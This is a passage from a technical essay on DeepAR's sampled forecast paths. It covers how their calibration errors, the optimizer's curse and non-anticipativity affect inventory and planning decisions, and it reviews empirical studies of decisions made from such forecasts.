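Scheduled sampling would then create almost the same error that made the intervals too narrow. A network with a long memory can do better because it has also received older true values, but scheduled sampling still pushes it towards weaker dependence.

The experiments on error accumulation are less conclusive than they look. *Progressive Neural Network for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lin, 2023) compared DeepAR with two newer networks on the output of two Australian solar plants. As the horizon grew from 20 to 200 half-hour steps, the loss of DeepAR's median forecast rose the fastest. Lin attributes this to errors that build up as DeepAR feeds its own values back. But the networks differ in many other ways, and each plant's dataset was a single series, whereas DeepAR is meant to learn from hundreds. A median forecast can also get worse over time while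 the intervals around it stay calibrated, and Lin did not test intervals over the longer horizons.

*Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that one recent network's error rose by up to 28.8% when it was fed its own predictions instead of the true values. Much of that increase is unavoidable, because the true values contain information that nobody has at the time of the forecast. In the example above, even a perfect model's error has a standard deviation of 1.00 one step ahead and 2.15 ten steps ahead. A fairer comparison is with networks trained to predict the whole horizon at once, and feeding predictions back did as well or better in 7 of 12 cases. The paper's comparisons were all of point forecasts.

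Adler and colleagues come closest to testing the calibration of sampled paths over long horizons. Three of the foundation models they tested forecast a block of steps at a time, so they reached 256 steps by feeding earlier forecasts back in. This was done either by continuing from each predicted quantile separately or by drawing 100 random paths, much as DeepAR does. Both methods gave overconfident forecasts, and more so with shorter blocks, which require more rounds of feedback. Random paths were generally better calibrated. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the quantile method's intervals often covered less than 35% of outcomes when they should have covered 50% on average. Two models that reach 256 steps without feedback tended to be better calibrated, with no clear bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

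It is unclear how far this applies to DeepAR. DeepAR feeds every step back into the model, so on this pattern it should be the most overconfident. But unlike the foundation models, it is trained for that use. The foundation models also output only marginal quantiles, so their random paths draw each step of a block independently and lose dependence between steps that DeepAR would keep. Adler and colleagues measured only the quantiles of single periods, so totals and peaks remain untested.

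*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests a closer relative of DeepAR, Amazon's foundation model Chronos-T5, which also samples one value at a time and feeds it back. Chronos-T5's average calibration error, pooled over all forecast steps, was 0.10, twice that of its successor Chronos-Bolt, which predicts quantiles for a whole block of steps. The two models differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the others. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, also report better paths when they avoid step-by-step sampling, and they attribute the difference to "snowballing error".

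### A wrong shape for each week

DeepAR's paths can also be wrong because the modeler chose the wrong family of distributions. Suppose one-step errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, but the model uses a normal distribution with the same variance. Its 50% interval is too wide and covers 67% of outcomes, while its 99% interval is too narrow and covers 98%. A shop that uses these forecasts to set its stock so that it runs out once in 200 weeks would run out about once in 100.

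Adler and colleagues found the first half of this pattern when they attached different output layers to the same five foundation models. Normal distributions gave intervals that were consistently too wide and had clearly the worst calibration. A Student's t, a mixture of several distribution families and directly predicted quantiles did about equally well. They tested intervals only up to 80%, so their results don't cover the tails.

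The choice of distribution family also affects later weeks in a path, because an unrealistic draw becomes an input. For example, if a normal distribution produces a draw of negative sales, the network has to continue from a kind of history that did not occur in its training data.

Adding up weeks reduces some of these errors. If weeks are only weakly dependent, the total over many weeks is close to normal whatever the shape of each week's distribution, so the forecast of the total is about right if its mean and variance are right. A peak depends directly on the tail, so the error from a wrong distribution family does not average out.

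### Errors that every week shares

A change in the environment makes forecasts of multi-week totals less accurate than forecasts of single weeks, because errors in the same direction add up while random noise partly cancels. Suppose mean weekly demand rises by 20%, from 100 to 120, while the model keeps its old forecast with independent weeks and a standard deviation of 30. The 0.95 quantile for one week still covers 84% of outcomes, but the 0.95 quantile for the four-week total, 499 units, covers only 62%. Over four weeks, the error in the mean is four times as large as for one week, while the standard deviation only doubles.

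Uncertainty about a product's normal level has the same effect, on a smaller scale. If the shop estimates the mean from six weeks of sales, the standard error is about 12 units. A simulation that treats this estimate as exact gives the four-week total a standard deviation of 60, but the real forecast error has a standard deviation of 77. The order of 499 units then covers 90% of outcomes instead of 95%.

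DeepAR can learn to allow for this kind of uncertainty. If week 7 turns out high, a sensible forecaster raises the estimate of the normal level and therefore the forecast for week 8. A network trained on thousands of short histories can learn to do the same. Because ancestral sampling feeds each drawn value back into the network, a path that starts high then stays somewhat high, and the paths spread out by the right amount. However, the network has to learn from data how strongly to respond, and the randomness in each week's draw is independent of the other weeks. If a good review lifts sales for two months but the network carries only two weeks of that effect forward, the distribution of total sales will be too narrow.

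Feeding sampled values back into the network can't account for uncertainty in its weights. Every path for every product uses the same fitted weights, so an error in them affects every path. Suppose the training data contain three Christmases. The network's estimate of how strongly sales rise in December depends on those three, and if this year's rise is larger, all 200 paths will be too low together, for hundreds of thousands of products. Adding more products doesn't solve this, because their sales histories all cover the same three Christmases.

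The tests described here can't measure this risk well. The ec-sub test covers a single year for all products, so a shared error would look like one piece of bad luck or not appear at all. Adler and colleagues leave shifts in the data to future work, and *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* does the same for joint calibration over time. A retailer can get some evidence by repeating the test of totals from many past starting dates, including the years when its market changed, and looking at each date separately.

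## What happens when an optimiser is run on sampled paths?

Once DeepAR has drawn its paths, the shop can pass them to an optimiser. The standard method is sample average approximation. It replaces each plan's expected cost with the plan's average cost over the sampled paths, and picks the plan with the lowest average. If F(x, path) is the cost of plan x on one path, the optimiser solves

minimise over x: (1/N) × Σ over the N paths, F(x, path)

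Suppose the shop places a single order to cover three weeks. As before, each missing unit costs 9 and each leftover unit costs 1. The shop has only model A's four paths from the first section, with totals of 210, 270, 330 and 390 units. An order of 330 leaves 120 and 60 units over on the first two paths, matches the third and falls 60 short on the fourth, so its average cost is (120 + 60 + 0 + 540) / 4 = 180. An order of 390 doesn't fall short on any of the paths and costs 90 on average. No other order does better, so the optimiser picks 390.

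The method works for any cost that a computer can calculate from a path, including costs that depend on a peak or a first crossing. It also works when the choices are discrete. *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* applies it to a knapsack problem, where the planner chooses which items to pack.

A plan's average over the paths can differ from its true expected cost for two reasons:

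average over paths − true cost = (average over paths − cost under the network's distribution) + (cost under the network's distribution − true cost)

The first bracket is Monte Carlo error. Shapiro (2003) notes in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* that each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many paths. The second bracket is model error, which does not depend on the number of paths. The standard guarantee, which *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025) restates, is that the chosen plan and its cost converge to the true optimum as the number of samples grows. This guarantee assumes that the samples come from the true distribution, so it covers only Monte Carlo error.

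The shop's overconfident model, with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 30, shows the effect of the second. The optimiser would predict a cost of 35 a week for its order of 126 units, but the shop would pay 58.

### Why the winning plan looks too cheap

Let f_N(x) be the average cost of plan x over N sampled paths, f(x) its true expected cost, and x* the plan with the lowest true expected cost. Even with a perfect model, the lowest value of f_N(x) across plans is on average below f(x*).

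1. The minimum of f_N over all plans is at most f_N(x*), because x* is one of the plans.
2. Averaging over all possible sets of N paths gives E[min f_N] ≤ E[f_N(x*)] = f(x*).

Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) published this argument in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* and also proved that the expected gap never widens as N grows. A real plan has to hedge against every possible future, but the optimiser hedges only against the sampled ones. In the example above, no sampled total exceeded 390, so the plan included no protection against a higher one.

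Suppose a planner compares ten plans that each have an expected cost of 100, with a standard deviation of 50 across paths, and evaluates each plan on its own 200 paths. Each plan's average cost then has a standard error of 50 / √200 = 3.54. On average, the lowest of ten independent normal values is 1.54 standard deviations below their mean, so the plan with the lowest average appears to cost 100 − 1.54 × 3.54 = 94.6. The table gives this figure for different numbers of paths and plans. The last column is for plans whose costs rise and fall together across paths.

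| Paths per plan | 10 plans, independent errors | 100 plans, independent errors | 10 plans, errors with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 99.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered a decision maker who has an unbiased estimate of each alternative's value and always takes the alternative with the highest estimate. The chosen alternative's estimate is too high on average, because overestimating an alternative makes it more likely to be chosen.

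If ten plans have the same true cost, it doesn't matter which one the optimiser picks. If the plans differ, it can also pick the wrong one. Suppose three plans have true costs of 96.5, 100 and 103.5, with one standard error between neighbours. Smith and Winkler's simulations imply that the optimiser would find the cheapest plan 73% of the time. On average, the chosen plan would appear to cost 95.7 but would really cost 97.6. This gap of 1.9, the disappointment, is 0.54 standard errors. The 2006 paper put it at 0.22, a figure replaced in the 2007 correction. The original numbers appear to have been calculated by comparing the estimate with the true value of the best alternative, which leaves out the loss from choosing a worse one.

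Sample average approximation evaluates every plan on the same paths, and this usually shrinks the curse. A path with heavy demand raises the cost of most plans together, and an error that all plans share can't change their ranking. Shapiro gives the formula for two plans:

Var(F₁ − F₂) = Var(F₁) + Var(F₂) − 2 × Cov(F₁, F₂)

If the costs of any two of the ten plans have a correlation of 0.9 across paths, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9) and falls from 5.4 to 1.7. The costs of neighbouring order quantities have a correlation close to 1. The shop's best weekly order has a true cost of 52.7. Optimising over 200 paths makes it look 0.4 cheaper, and using 20 paths makes it look 3.5 cheaper.

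The bias fades more slowly when many quite different plans are almost equally good. According to Shapiro, it then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, and *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) found cases where it was still significant at large sample sizes. When the true cost exceeds the sampled one, using more paths makes the gap smaller, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the chance of this happening does not vanish as N grows.

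Comparing decisions on the same sampled paths doesn't always reduce variance. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, warn that the technique is provably better only for a limited class of systems. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) recommend it in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, but it increases the variance in their own example of a boat that can take one of two routes. The routes take 100 and 1 on average in an east wind, and 50 and 51 in a west wind. The wind that slows the boat on the first route speeds it up on the second, so the covariance is negative. If the winds are equally likely, these averages give the difference between the routes a variance of about 2,500 when both face the same wind, and 1,250 when each faces a separately sampled wind.

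### Errors that fresh paths can't expose

A planner can remove the Monte Carlo optimism by drawing a second set of paths and calculating the chosen plan's cost on those. But the second set comes from the same network and has the same errors. Suppose a retailer can promote one of ten products. Each promotion would earn 100, and the network's forecasts of these profits have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15. The retailer promotes the product with the highest forecast, which is about 123 on average, and earns 100. Drawing fresh paths for that product would give the same forecast, however many the retailer drew.

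Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large this effect can be. They simulated matching refugees to cities to maximise employment, in a setting where no matching could beat random assignment. They then used a published method that predicts each refugee's chance of employment in each city, matches people by those predictions, and uses predictions again to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain was about 60%. Studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75% with similar methods.

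They also examined the usual justifications for trusting such estimates, which are that the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and that the analyst trained one model to choose the decisions and a separate one to evaluate them. The false gains can remain even when both are true, because the two models can have the same bias, and a new policy gives more weight to cases that were rare in the data. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, all but two relied on a model to evaluate the benefit.

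An inventory planner who knows last week's demand in full can calculate what every possible order would have cost. This is an advantage over refugee placement, where nobody can observe how a refugee in one city would have fared in another.

### Deciding with tomorrow's information

When a plan includes later decisions, an optimiser can also go wrong by treating each sampled path as known in advance. Suppose a seller has one unit, which will fetch 50 today and either 20 or 80 tomorrow, with equal chance. The optimiser sells today on the path where the price falls and tomorrow on the path where it rises, earning an average of (50 + 80) / 2 = 65. A real seller doesn't know which path will occur, so will earn 50 on average whether they sell today or wait.

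The optimiser has violated non-anticipativity, the rule that a decision may depend only on what the planner has observed by then. Drawing more paths doesn't help, because the average stays at 65. The same mistake in the shop's weekly problem would give an expected cost of zero, since the order on each path would equal that path's demand. Planning for one path at a time is the extreme case of the optimism that Mak and colleagues proved.

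Requiring the same decision today on every path fixes the two-day example, but the error returns over three days. Let the price be 55 today, 50 tomorrow, and 20 or 80 the day after. If an optimiser fixes only today's decision, it can still choose on each path between tomorrow's 50 and the final price. That choice again averages 65, so the optimiser waits rather than selling now for 55. Tomorrow, however, the seller must choose between 50 for certain and 50 on average, so waiting loses 5 on average compared with selling today, instead of gaining the 10 the optimiser calculated.

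### Two stages, many stages and re-planning

The three-day calculation is a two-stage program. First-stage decisions are the same on every path, while second-stage decisions may differ between paths, as if the planner learned the whole future right after the first stage. This assumption is accurate for a shop that orders its Christmas stock in October and decides in January how much of the leftover stock to sell to a discounter, but not for a shop that orders every week.

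A multistage program has a decision in every period, and each decision depends only on the values observed so far. To solve one numerically, planners often use a scenario tree, which starts from today and branches into several possible values for the next period, each of which branches again for the period after. Paths that pass through the same node have the same past, so they must share the same decision there.

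DeepAR's ordinary sample paths don't form such a tree, because they share the observed history and then separate at the first draw. If the network uses a normal distribution, no two paths will have exactly the same demand in week 7. A week 7 demand of 116.3 units therefore identifies a single path, which gives the optimiser the demand in weeks 8 and 9 as well. Shapiro makes the general point that sampling whole paths solves the two-stage version of the problem, even in the limit of infinitely many paths.

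The remedy is to sample conditionally, drawing several values for week 7 and then, for each of those, several values for week 8. DeepAR can do this by copying its hidden state at every node of the resulting tree. But with 20 branches at each node, the tree has 8,000 paths after three weeks and 25.6 billion after eight. Because such large multistage programs are so hard to solve, *Assessing Policy Quality in Multi-stage Stochastic Programming* (Chiralaksanakul and Morton, 2003) generates workable policies by simulation and estimates how far each one could be from the best.

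A common compromise is to solve a small problem repeatedly. Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020), in *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming*, describe the procedure for DeepAR, which they tested in a lot-sizing experiment that the next section covers:

1. Observe the latest demand and update the network's hidden state, without retraining.
2. Draw new paths from that state.
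3. Solve a two-stage program over those paths.
4. Carry out only the decision for the current period.
5. Repeat in the next period.

They also tested a version that needs less computation because it replaces all the paths with a single path of expected values. For the shop's weekly order, that version would order 100 units and predict a cost of zero, when the true expected cost is about 120.

Re-planning lets the planner respond to news, but each decision still comes from a program that assumes too much knowledge of the future. The seller in the three-day example would plan again tomorrow, when the 55 is no longer available. Sinclair and colleagues measured how far such a rule falls short of the best possible policy in two simulated problems small enough to solve exactly. In one, an employer hires 60% of candidates, who arrive one at a time, and in the other, an airline accepts or rejects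 booking requests.

| Number of arrivals | Loss in hiring | Loss in airline bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The losses are small because a decision goes wrong only if hindsight overstates the value of one action more than another. If it overstated the value of hiring a candidate and of waiting for the next by the same amount, the ranking would stay correct. In the three-day example, it overstates the value of waiting by 15 but doesn't overstate the value of selling. Sinclair and colleagues prove that in some problems the total loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the result for hiring doesn't necessarily apply elsewhere.

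### When the decision changes the series

Evaluating every plan on one set of paths makes sense only if the series would have taken the same values under every plan. Sinclair and colleagues' method relies on this condition. Their example is a cloud company that must place virtual machines on physical servers. Where it puts one machine has no direct effect on which requests arrive next, so the requests are exogenous. The space left on each server is endogenous because it responds to the company's decisions.

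Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, sort the variables in an Amazon ordering problem in the same way. They treat demand, prices, purchase costs and delivery times as exogenous. Stock is endogenous, but they can calculate it from the orders and the demand with simple arithmetic. They can therefore replay past demand against any ordering rule, including rules that Amazon has never used. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) makes the same division, and specifies that the exogenous demand is uncensored, meaning what customers wanted rather than what they managed to buy.

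A forecast of an endogenous series can fail as soon as the company changes its policy. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of the total volume of goods arriving at a retailer's warehouses, which depends on the ordering rule. In two real deployments of new rules, they compared a network trained on data from earlier rules with the same network trained on simulations of the new rule. Two weeks ahead, the network trained on old data had an average error of 14.8% in the first deployment and 27.8% in the second, compared with 11.7% and 15.3% for the network trained on simulations. The simulator's product-level orders explained only 24% of the variation in real orders, but it reproduced how the total responded to the new rule.

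Pricing breaks the condition because customers react to the price. A planner might give DeepAR the price as a covariate and draw a set of paths for each candidate price. But the network learns how prices and sales moved together in the past, which can be quite different from how changing the price affects sales.

Suppose the shop charges 10 in ordinary weeks and sells 100 units, and charges 12 in busy weeks and sells 130. Each increase of 1 in the price actually loses 10 sales, so busy weeks would have brought 150 units at a price of 10. If no covariate marks the busy weeks, the network learns that each increase of 1 goes with 15 more sales. An optimiser then raises the price as high as it can. At 14, the forecast is 160 units and revenue of 2,240, but an ordinary week would bring 60 units and revenue of 840, less than the 1,000 earned at a price of 10.

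These forecasts could pass every calibration test on past data, because the weeks with high prices were also the busy ones. Madeka and colleagues can treat prices as exogenous mainly because the retailer matches its competitors' prices. A shop that sets its own prices would have to vary some of them at random to learn how customers respond.

Stockouts break the condition less visibly, because the order determines how much of the demand the shop gets to see:

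sales = min(demand, stock)

Suppose a leftover unit costs as much as a lost sale, so the best order is the median demand, 100 units. The shop orders 100, fits a normal distribution to its sales and orders the median of that distribution next time. Sales can't exceed the order of 100, so they average only 88. Ordering 88 lowers average sales to 81, the next round lowers them to 76, and they keep falling without limit. At the shop's usual costs of 9 for a lost sale and 1 for a leftover unit, the order falls less, from 138 to about 131, and stays there. The shop then runs out about one week in seven instead of one in ten.

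DeepAR breaks this loop by marking stockout weeks as missing, but this discards the sales from those weeks. Madeka and colleagues recover some of the lost demand from visits to product pages. If 600 visits while a product was in stock led to 30 sales, and 400 more people visited after it ran out, they would estimate demand at 30 + 0.05 × 400 = 50 units. This assumes the later visitors would have bought at the same rate.

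A shop without such a signal needs more data. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) calculates that if only a fraction r of the records in a log of sales and available stock are usable, the shop needs 1/r times as many records. The result holds only if the stock levels in the data don't depend on earlier demand, and routine ordering can violate that condition. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) concludes that a manager who sees only sales has to experiment to some extent, which in practice means sometimes ordering more than seems best to learn the true demand.

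### Defences and what they cost

The most basic defence is to measure a plan's out-of-sample cost, its cost on outcomes the optimiser did not use. Fresh paths are enough to measure Monte Carlo error. In Mak and colleagues' method, the planner estimates the chosen plan's cost on a large new set of paths, then solves the whole problem, say, 30 more times, each on a separate set, and averages the minimum costs. By the two-line proof, this average underestimates the lowest achievable cost on average, so subtracting it from the chosen plan's estimated cost gives a cautious estimate of how much a better plan could save. *Data-Driven Sample Average Approximation with Covariate Information* (2022) runs a similar check with 30 sets of 1,000 samples, but draws them from the true distribution, which is possible only in a simulation.

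Detecting model error takes real outcomes, which are scarce. At the overconfident model's order of 126 units, the shop's weekly cost has a standard deviation of about 75, so its average over a year has a standard error of about 10. One year would probably be enough to show that the predicted cost of 35 was wrong, since the true figure is 58. It would not be enough to show that an order of 138 is better, because that order saves about 6 a week and the random error in a year's comparison of the two orders is as large as that saving. A retailer can reduce the random error by pooling thousands of products, but errors that all products share will remain.

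Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior estimate before choosing. In the promotion example, suppose true profits vary between products with a standard deviation of 15 around a mean of 100, and forecast errors also have a standard deviation of 15. The best estimate then lies halfway between the forecast and the mean, so a forecast of 130 becomes 115. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the planner would get the prior distribution. A retailer with a long record of forecasts and outcomes can estimate one, but a company launching its first product can't.

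Wang, Cevik and Bodur note that two-stage programs scale badly with the number of paths, so planners usually solve them with a small set. Scenario reduction replaces many paths with a few representative ones, each with a weight. Suppose the shop merges model A's four totals in pairs, 210 with 270 and 330 with 390, and keeps the averages, 240 and 360. The optimiser then chooses an order of 360 units, with an expected cost of 60. Over the original four paths, that order has an average cost of 135, compared with 90 for the best order of 390 units, which the optimiser missed because averaging removed the 390 path. Keeping actual paths, such as 270 and 390, would have led to the best order here, but the expected cost would still have been 60 instead of 90.

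Distributionally robust optimisation addresses errors in the distribution itself. The planner specifies a set of distributions around the estimated one and picks the plan whose worst expected cost across the set is lowest:

minimise over x: max over distributions P in the set, E_P[F(x, path)]

Suppose the shop suspects its model is overconfident and considers every normal distribution with mean 100 and a standard deviation between 20 and 30. The widest one always gives the highest expected cost, so the shop plans for that one and orders 138 units instead of 126. If the standard deviation is really 30, this saves about 6 a week on average. If the model was right, it costs about 5 a week more. If the standard deviation is really 40, outside the range considered, the expected cost is 74 a week, compared with the 53 the shop had calculated as its worst case.

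The robust approach does seem to make the optimiser's calculated costs more reliable. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) shows that the sample average can fail to keep the chance of disappointment within strict limits, and that a robust version can meet them. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) measured how far the actual cost exceeded the optimiser's calculated cost. The excess was more than 100% in the worst cases for the ordinary stochastic program, and smaller for the robust models.

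A plan with a more reliable cost estimate isn't necessarily cheaper. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, point out that robust plans sometimes do better than sample average approximation on new outcomes, but aren't guaranteed to. They prove that a planner can always beat it by also considering plans that assume the best case in the set of distributions, but such plans are more sensitive to model error. In newsvendor experiments with three products, *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) found that the actual cost of robust plans still exceeded the calculated cost on average. Letting the set of distributions depend on the decision reduced the excess, but took more computing time.

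## Have decisions made from DeepAR's paths been better?

To find out whether a forecast saves money, an experimenter has to make decisions from it, apply them to sales the model hasn't seen, and add up the costs. Wang, Cevik and Bodur did this for a factory, using the re-planning procedure from the previous section. Other researchers have used DeepAR to set reorder levels, cloud capacity and orders in a simulated supply chain.

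### Planning a factory's production

The factory makes several products on shared equipment, and in each period the planner decides which ones to make and how many. Starting a product has a fixed cost, the goods are ready one period later, and work beyond normal capacity requires overtime pay. Storing leftover goods has a cost, and so does making customers wait when the factory can't fill their orders. Stock and waiting orders carry over from one period to the next, so in principle the planner needs whole demand paths.

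Wang and colleagues took the demand from two public retail sales datasets. One contains weekly Walmart sales by store and department from February 2010 to autumn 2012, and the experiment covered the last eight weeks. The other contains sales from the grocery chain Corporación Favorita, and the experiment covered the last twelve periods.

They compared three forecasters. AR(1) predicts each value from the one before it, like the shop's rule in the section on drawing paths. A moving average model predicts from the most recent forecast errors. DeepAR took about twelve hours to train, while fitting the other two took less than ten minutes.

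With each forecaster, the planner made up to three kinds of plan:

- The expected-demand plan treats the mean forecast as certain.
- The high-demand plan treats the top of each period's 90% interval as certain.
- The scenario plan solves a two-stage program over sampled paths.

Only the scenario plan uses paths. The other two need a mean or a quantile for each period.

The study measures cost as the gap to perfect information, which is how much more a plan cost than the best plan made with all future demand known. A gap of 10% means that the factory spent 110 where the best plan would have cost 100. The table gives average gaps over 50 groups of products, and the paper shows the gaps missing from the table only in charts.

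| Data and plan | AR(1) | Moving average | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 8 periods, expected demand | 16.8% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Walmart, 8 periods, high demand | – | – | 15.0% |
| Favorita, 12 periods, expected demand | – | – | 27.7% |
| Favorita, 12 periods, high demand | 150.7% | 142.7% | 32.7% |

On Walmart's sales, DeepAR's expected-demand plans cost about 7% less than AR(1)'s but only about 1% less than the moving average's. The three product groups where AR(1) did worst account for about a quarter of the average difference between AR(1) and DeepAR across all 50 groups. In those three, AR(1)'s average gap was 46.6% and DeepAR's was 12.3%. In the three groups where AR(1) did best, the gaps were 7.0% for AR(1) and 6.5% for DeepAR.

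DeepAR led to worse plans than the moving average or AR(1) when the plan covered only two weeks of Walmart's sales. Sales peaked at the start of the test, and DeepAR's forecasts then fell too quickly. Its median forecasts for the two weeks missed by 26% of total demand, compared with 20% for the moving average and 22% for AR(1).

### The plans that used paths

Scenario plans take far longer to compute, so Wang and colleagues ran them on a smaller problem, with 30 groups of three products and horizons of two to five periods. They used 9 paths for Walmart and 15 for Favorita, the most their computer could handle in three hours. At a horizon of five, the three-hour limit allows about 90 seconds for each of the 120 programs.

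DeepAR's scenario plans did best overall. The paper reports that they improved the gap by an average of 20% over AR(1)'s scenario plans. On Favorita's sales, scenario plans beat expected-demand plans for every forecaster, with a large gain for DeepAR. On Walmart's sales, DeepAR's expected-demand plan beat its own scenario plan at horizons of four and five. It also beat the scenario plans made with the two simpler forecasters.

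With so few paths, a scenario plan can easily miss high demand. For any one product and week, there is a 39% chance that none of 9 paths exceeds the true 0.9 quantile, and a 21% chance with 15 paths. The Walmart result may therefore reflect Monte Carlo error rather than a fault in DeepAR's distribution. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that they scored every plan on the one future that happened. A scenario plan should be cheaper on average over many futures, but it can cost more in any one of them.

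### How much weight can the factory study bear?

Wang and colleagues drew the Walmart series at random from a subset in which the forecasters' accuracy differed noticeably. That makes sense for studying how accuracy affects cost, but the results probably overstate how much a retailer would gain by switching to DeepAR across all its products.

DeepAR's covariates for Walmart also included the actual temperature and fuel price for the weeks it was forecasting, which a real planner would not know. The two simpler models used no covariates. They also can't learn a yearly pattern, so a seasonal method would have been a harder test.

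The test also covered the same eight weeks, in September and October 2012, for all 50 product groups. A single unexpected event in those weeks could have affected every group, so the results provide much less independent evidence than 50 separate tests would. The period doesn't include Christmas.

The high-demand results are weaker evidence for DeepAR than they look, although they seem to favour it most. The other two forecasters' plans cost about two and a half times as much as plans made with perfect foresight, but the study measured only what plans cost in a future where the worst didn't happen. A high-demand plan is meant to insure against the worst, so this measure favours narrow intervals, whether or not they are calibrated. A forecaster that gave its mean as the worst case would have scored 27.7% on Favorita's sales, better than DeepAR's 32.7%. The study doesn't report how often demand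 exceeded the planned level, so DeepAR's intervals could have been either well calibrated or too narrow.

Wang and colleagues also cite the 0.9-risk of total demand, which on Walmart's sales was 1.08 for DeepAR and 1.57 for each of the others. However, they print the faulty formula from the DeepAR supplement, which swaps the weights on forecasts that are too high and too low, and they seem to have used it. Under the correct formula, a risk of 1.08 would mean that DeepAR's 0.9 quantile was typically about 60% below actual demand or more than 500% above it. Neither is believable, because two weeks into the test its median forecasts for the remaining weeks missed by only 13%. With the weights swapped, 1.08 means the quantile was typically about 60% above actual demand. The swapped score gives the larger penalty to forecasts above demand, where a 0.9 quantile should usually be, so it also favours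 narrow forecasts.

### Setting a reorder level

DeepAR did less well in Wojtasik and Bruzda (2025), *Achieving Service Level and Sustainability Goals Through Targeted Inventory Forecasting*, which compares it with statistical methods designed for the decision. A company checks its stock every month and, if the stock has fallen below a reorder level r, orders a fixed quantity Q. It wants a certain fill rate, which is the share of demand that it meets directly from stock. With a target of 99% and Q = 25,000, it can leave 250 units unmet per order on average. The reorder level then solves

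average of max(demand − r, 0) = Q × (1 − target) = 250

where demand is the total until the next order can arrive. If delivery is immediate, this is one month's demand and a marginal distribution is enough. If delivery takes a month, the company needs the distribution of a two-month total.

The data were monthly shipments from the M3 forecasting competition. After Wojtasik and Bruzda removed series that didn't suit the ordering rule, 97 remained for Q = 25,000 and 68 for Q = 50,000, fewer than the hundreds that AWS recommends for DeepAR. The table shows the results for Q = 25,000 and a 99% target over roughly the last 40 months. The cost per unit of demand combines a linear charge for stock with a quadratic charge for shortages.

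| Method | Fill rate, immediate delivery | Cost | Fill rate, one-month delivery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, normal errors | 99.27% | 70.4 | 99.36% | 85.3 |
| Smoothing, resampled past errors | 99.15% | 66.0 | 99.26% | 82.7 |
| Smoothing of both mean and variance | 99.04% | 58.4 | 99.02% | 68.0 |
| Direct model of the reorder level | 99.05% | 63.4 | 98.69% | 77.9 |
| Score-driven model | 99.08% | 70.3 | 98.61% | 93.5 |
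| DeepAR | 98.93% | 66.7 | 98.75% | 79.9 |
| Average of the six | 99.15% | 60.4 | 99.13% | 69.8 |

Using DeepAR led to the lowest stock in all eight settings in the paper's main tables, but the fill rate fell short of its target in all eight. A fill rate of 98.75% instead of 99% means 25% more unmet demand than planned, and across the eight settings the excess ranged from 6% to 25%. The shortfalls could be explained by DeepAR's distributions being too narrow at the top, or by its forecasts being too low throughout.

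DeepAR ranked fifth or sixth of the seven methods on cost when delivery was immediate, and between second and fourth when delivery took a month and the decision depended on a two-month total. The study did not test whether the dependence between months in DeepAR's samples was the reason for the better ranking.

Wojtasik and Bruzda then spent about 14 hours, instead of 15 minutes, searching for good network settings for each configuration. DeepAR came closer to the target fill rate when delivery was immediate, but the results were mixed when delivery took a month. A company with a hundred or so series would probably do better with smoothing of both mean and variance, which was cheaper than the original DeepAR in seven of the eight cases.

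### Renting servers and filling a supply chain

Amazon researchers, including two who developed DeepAR, tested it on a decision in their own business. In *A simple and effective predictive resource scaling heuristic for large-scale cloud applications*, Flunkert, Rebjock and colleagues (2020) decide how many servers an application should run. New servers take from a few minutes to half an hour to become available, and the provider can add only a limited number at a time. Idle servers cost money, and too few servers slow the application down. The researchers penalize each five-minute step with a pinball loss whose weight reflects how much the owner wants to avoid a shortage.

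Every hour, DeepAR forecast the next two days, and the researchers compared two ways of using the result. One passed samples to an optimiser. The other was a simple rule:

1. Take the chosen quantile of demand for each step.
2. Work backwards from the end. If a step needs more servers than the provider could add in time, raise the step before it.
3. Request the extra servers early, by the average delay.

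Suppose the quantiles for four steps are 10, 10, 40 and 60 servers, and the provider can add 15 per step. The rule raises the third step to 45, the second to 30 and the first to 15, so the application reaches 60 on time.

In simulations on two artificial datasets, the rule compared favourably with the optimiser and needed a fraction of the computing time. The optimiser's solver stopped after 500 iterations, so it may not always have found the best plan. An even simpler policy kept as many servers as the busiest moment of the past day or week had required. On six hours of data from 1,000 real Amazon applications, this policy had a lower median loss than the rule, but its worst losses were larger.

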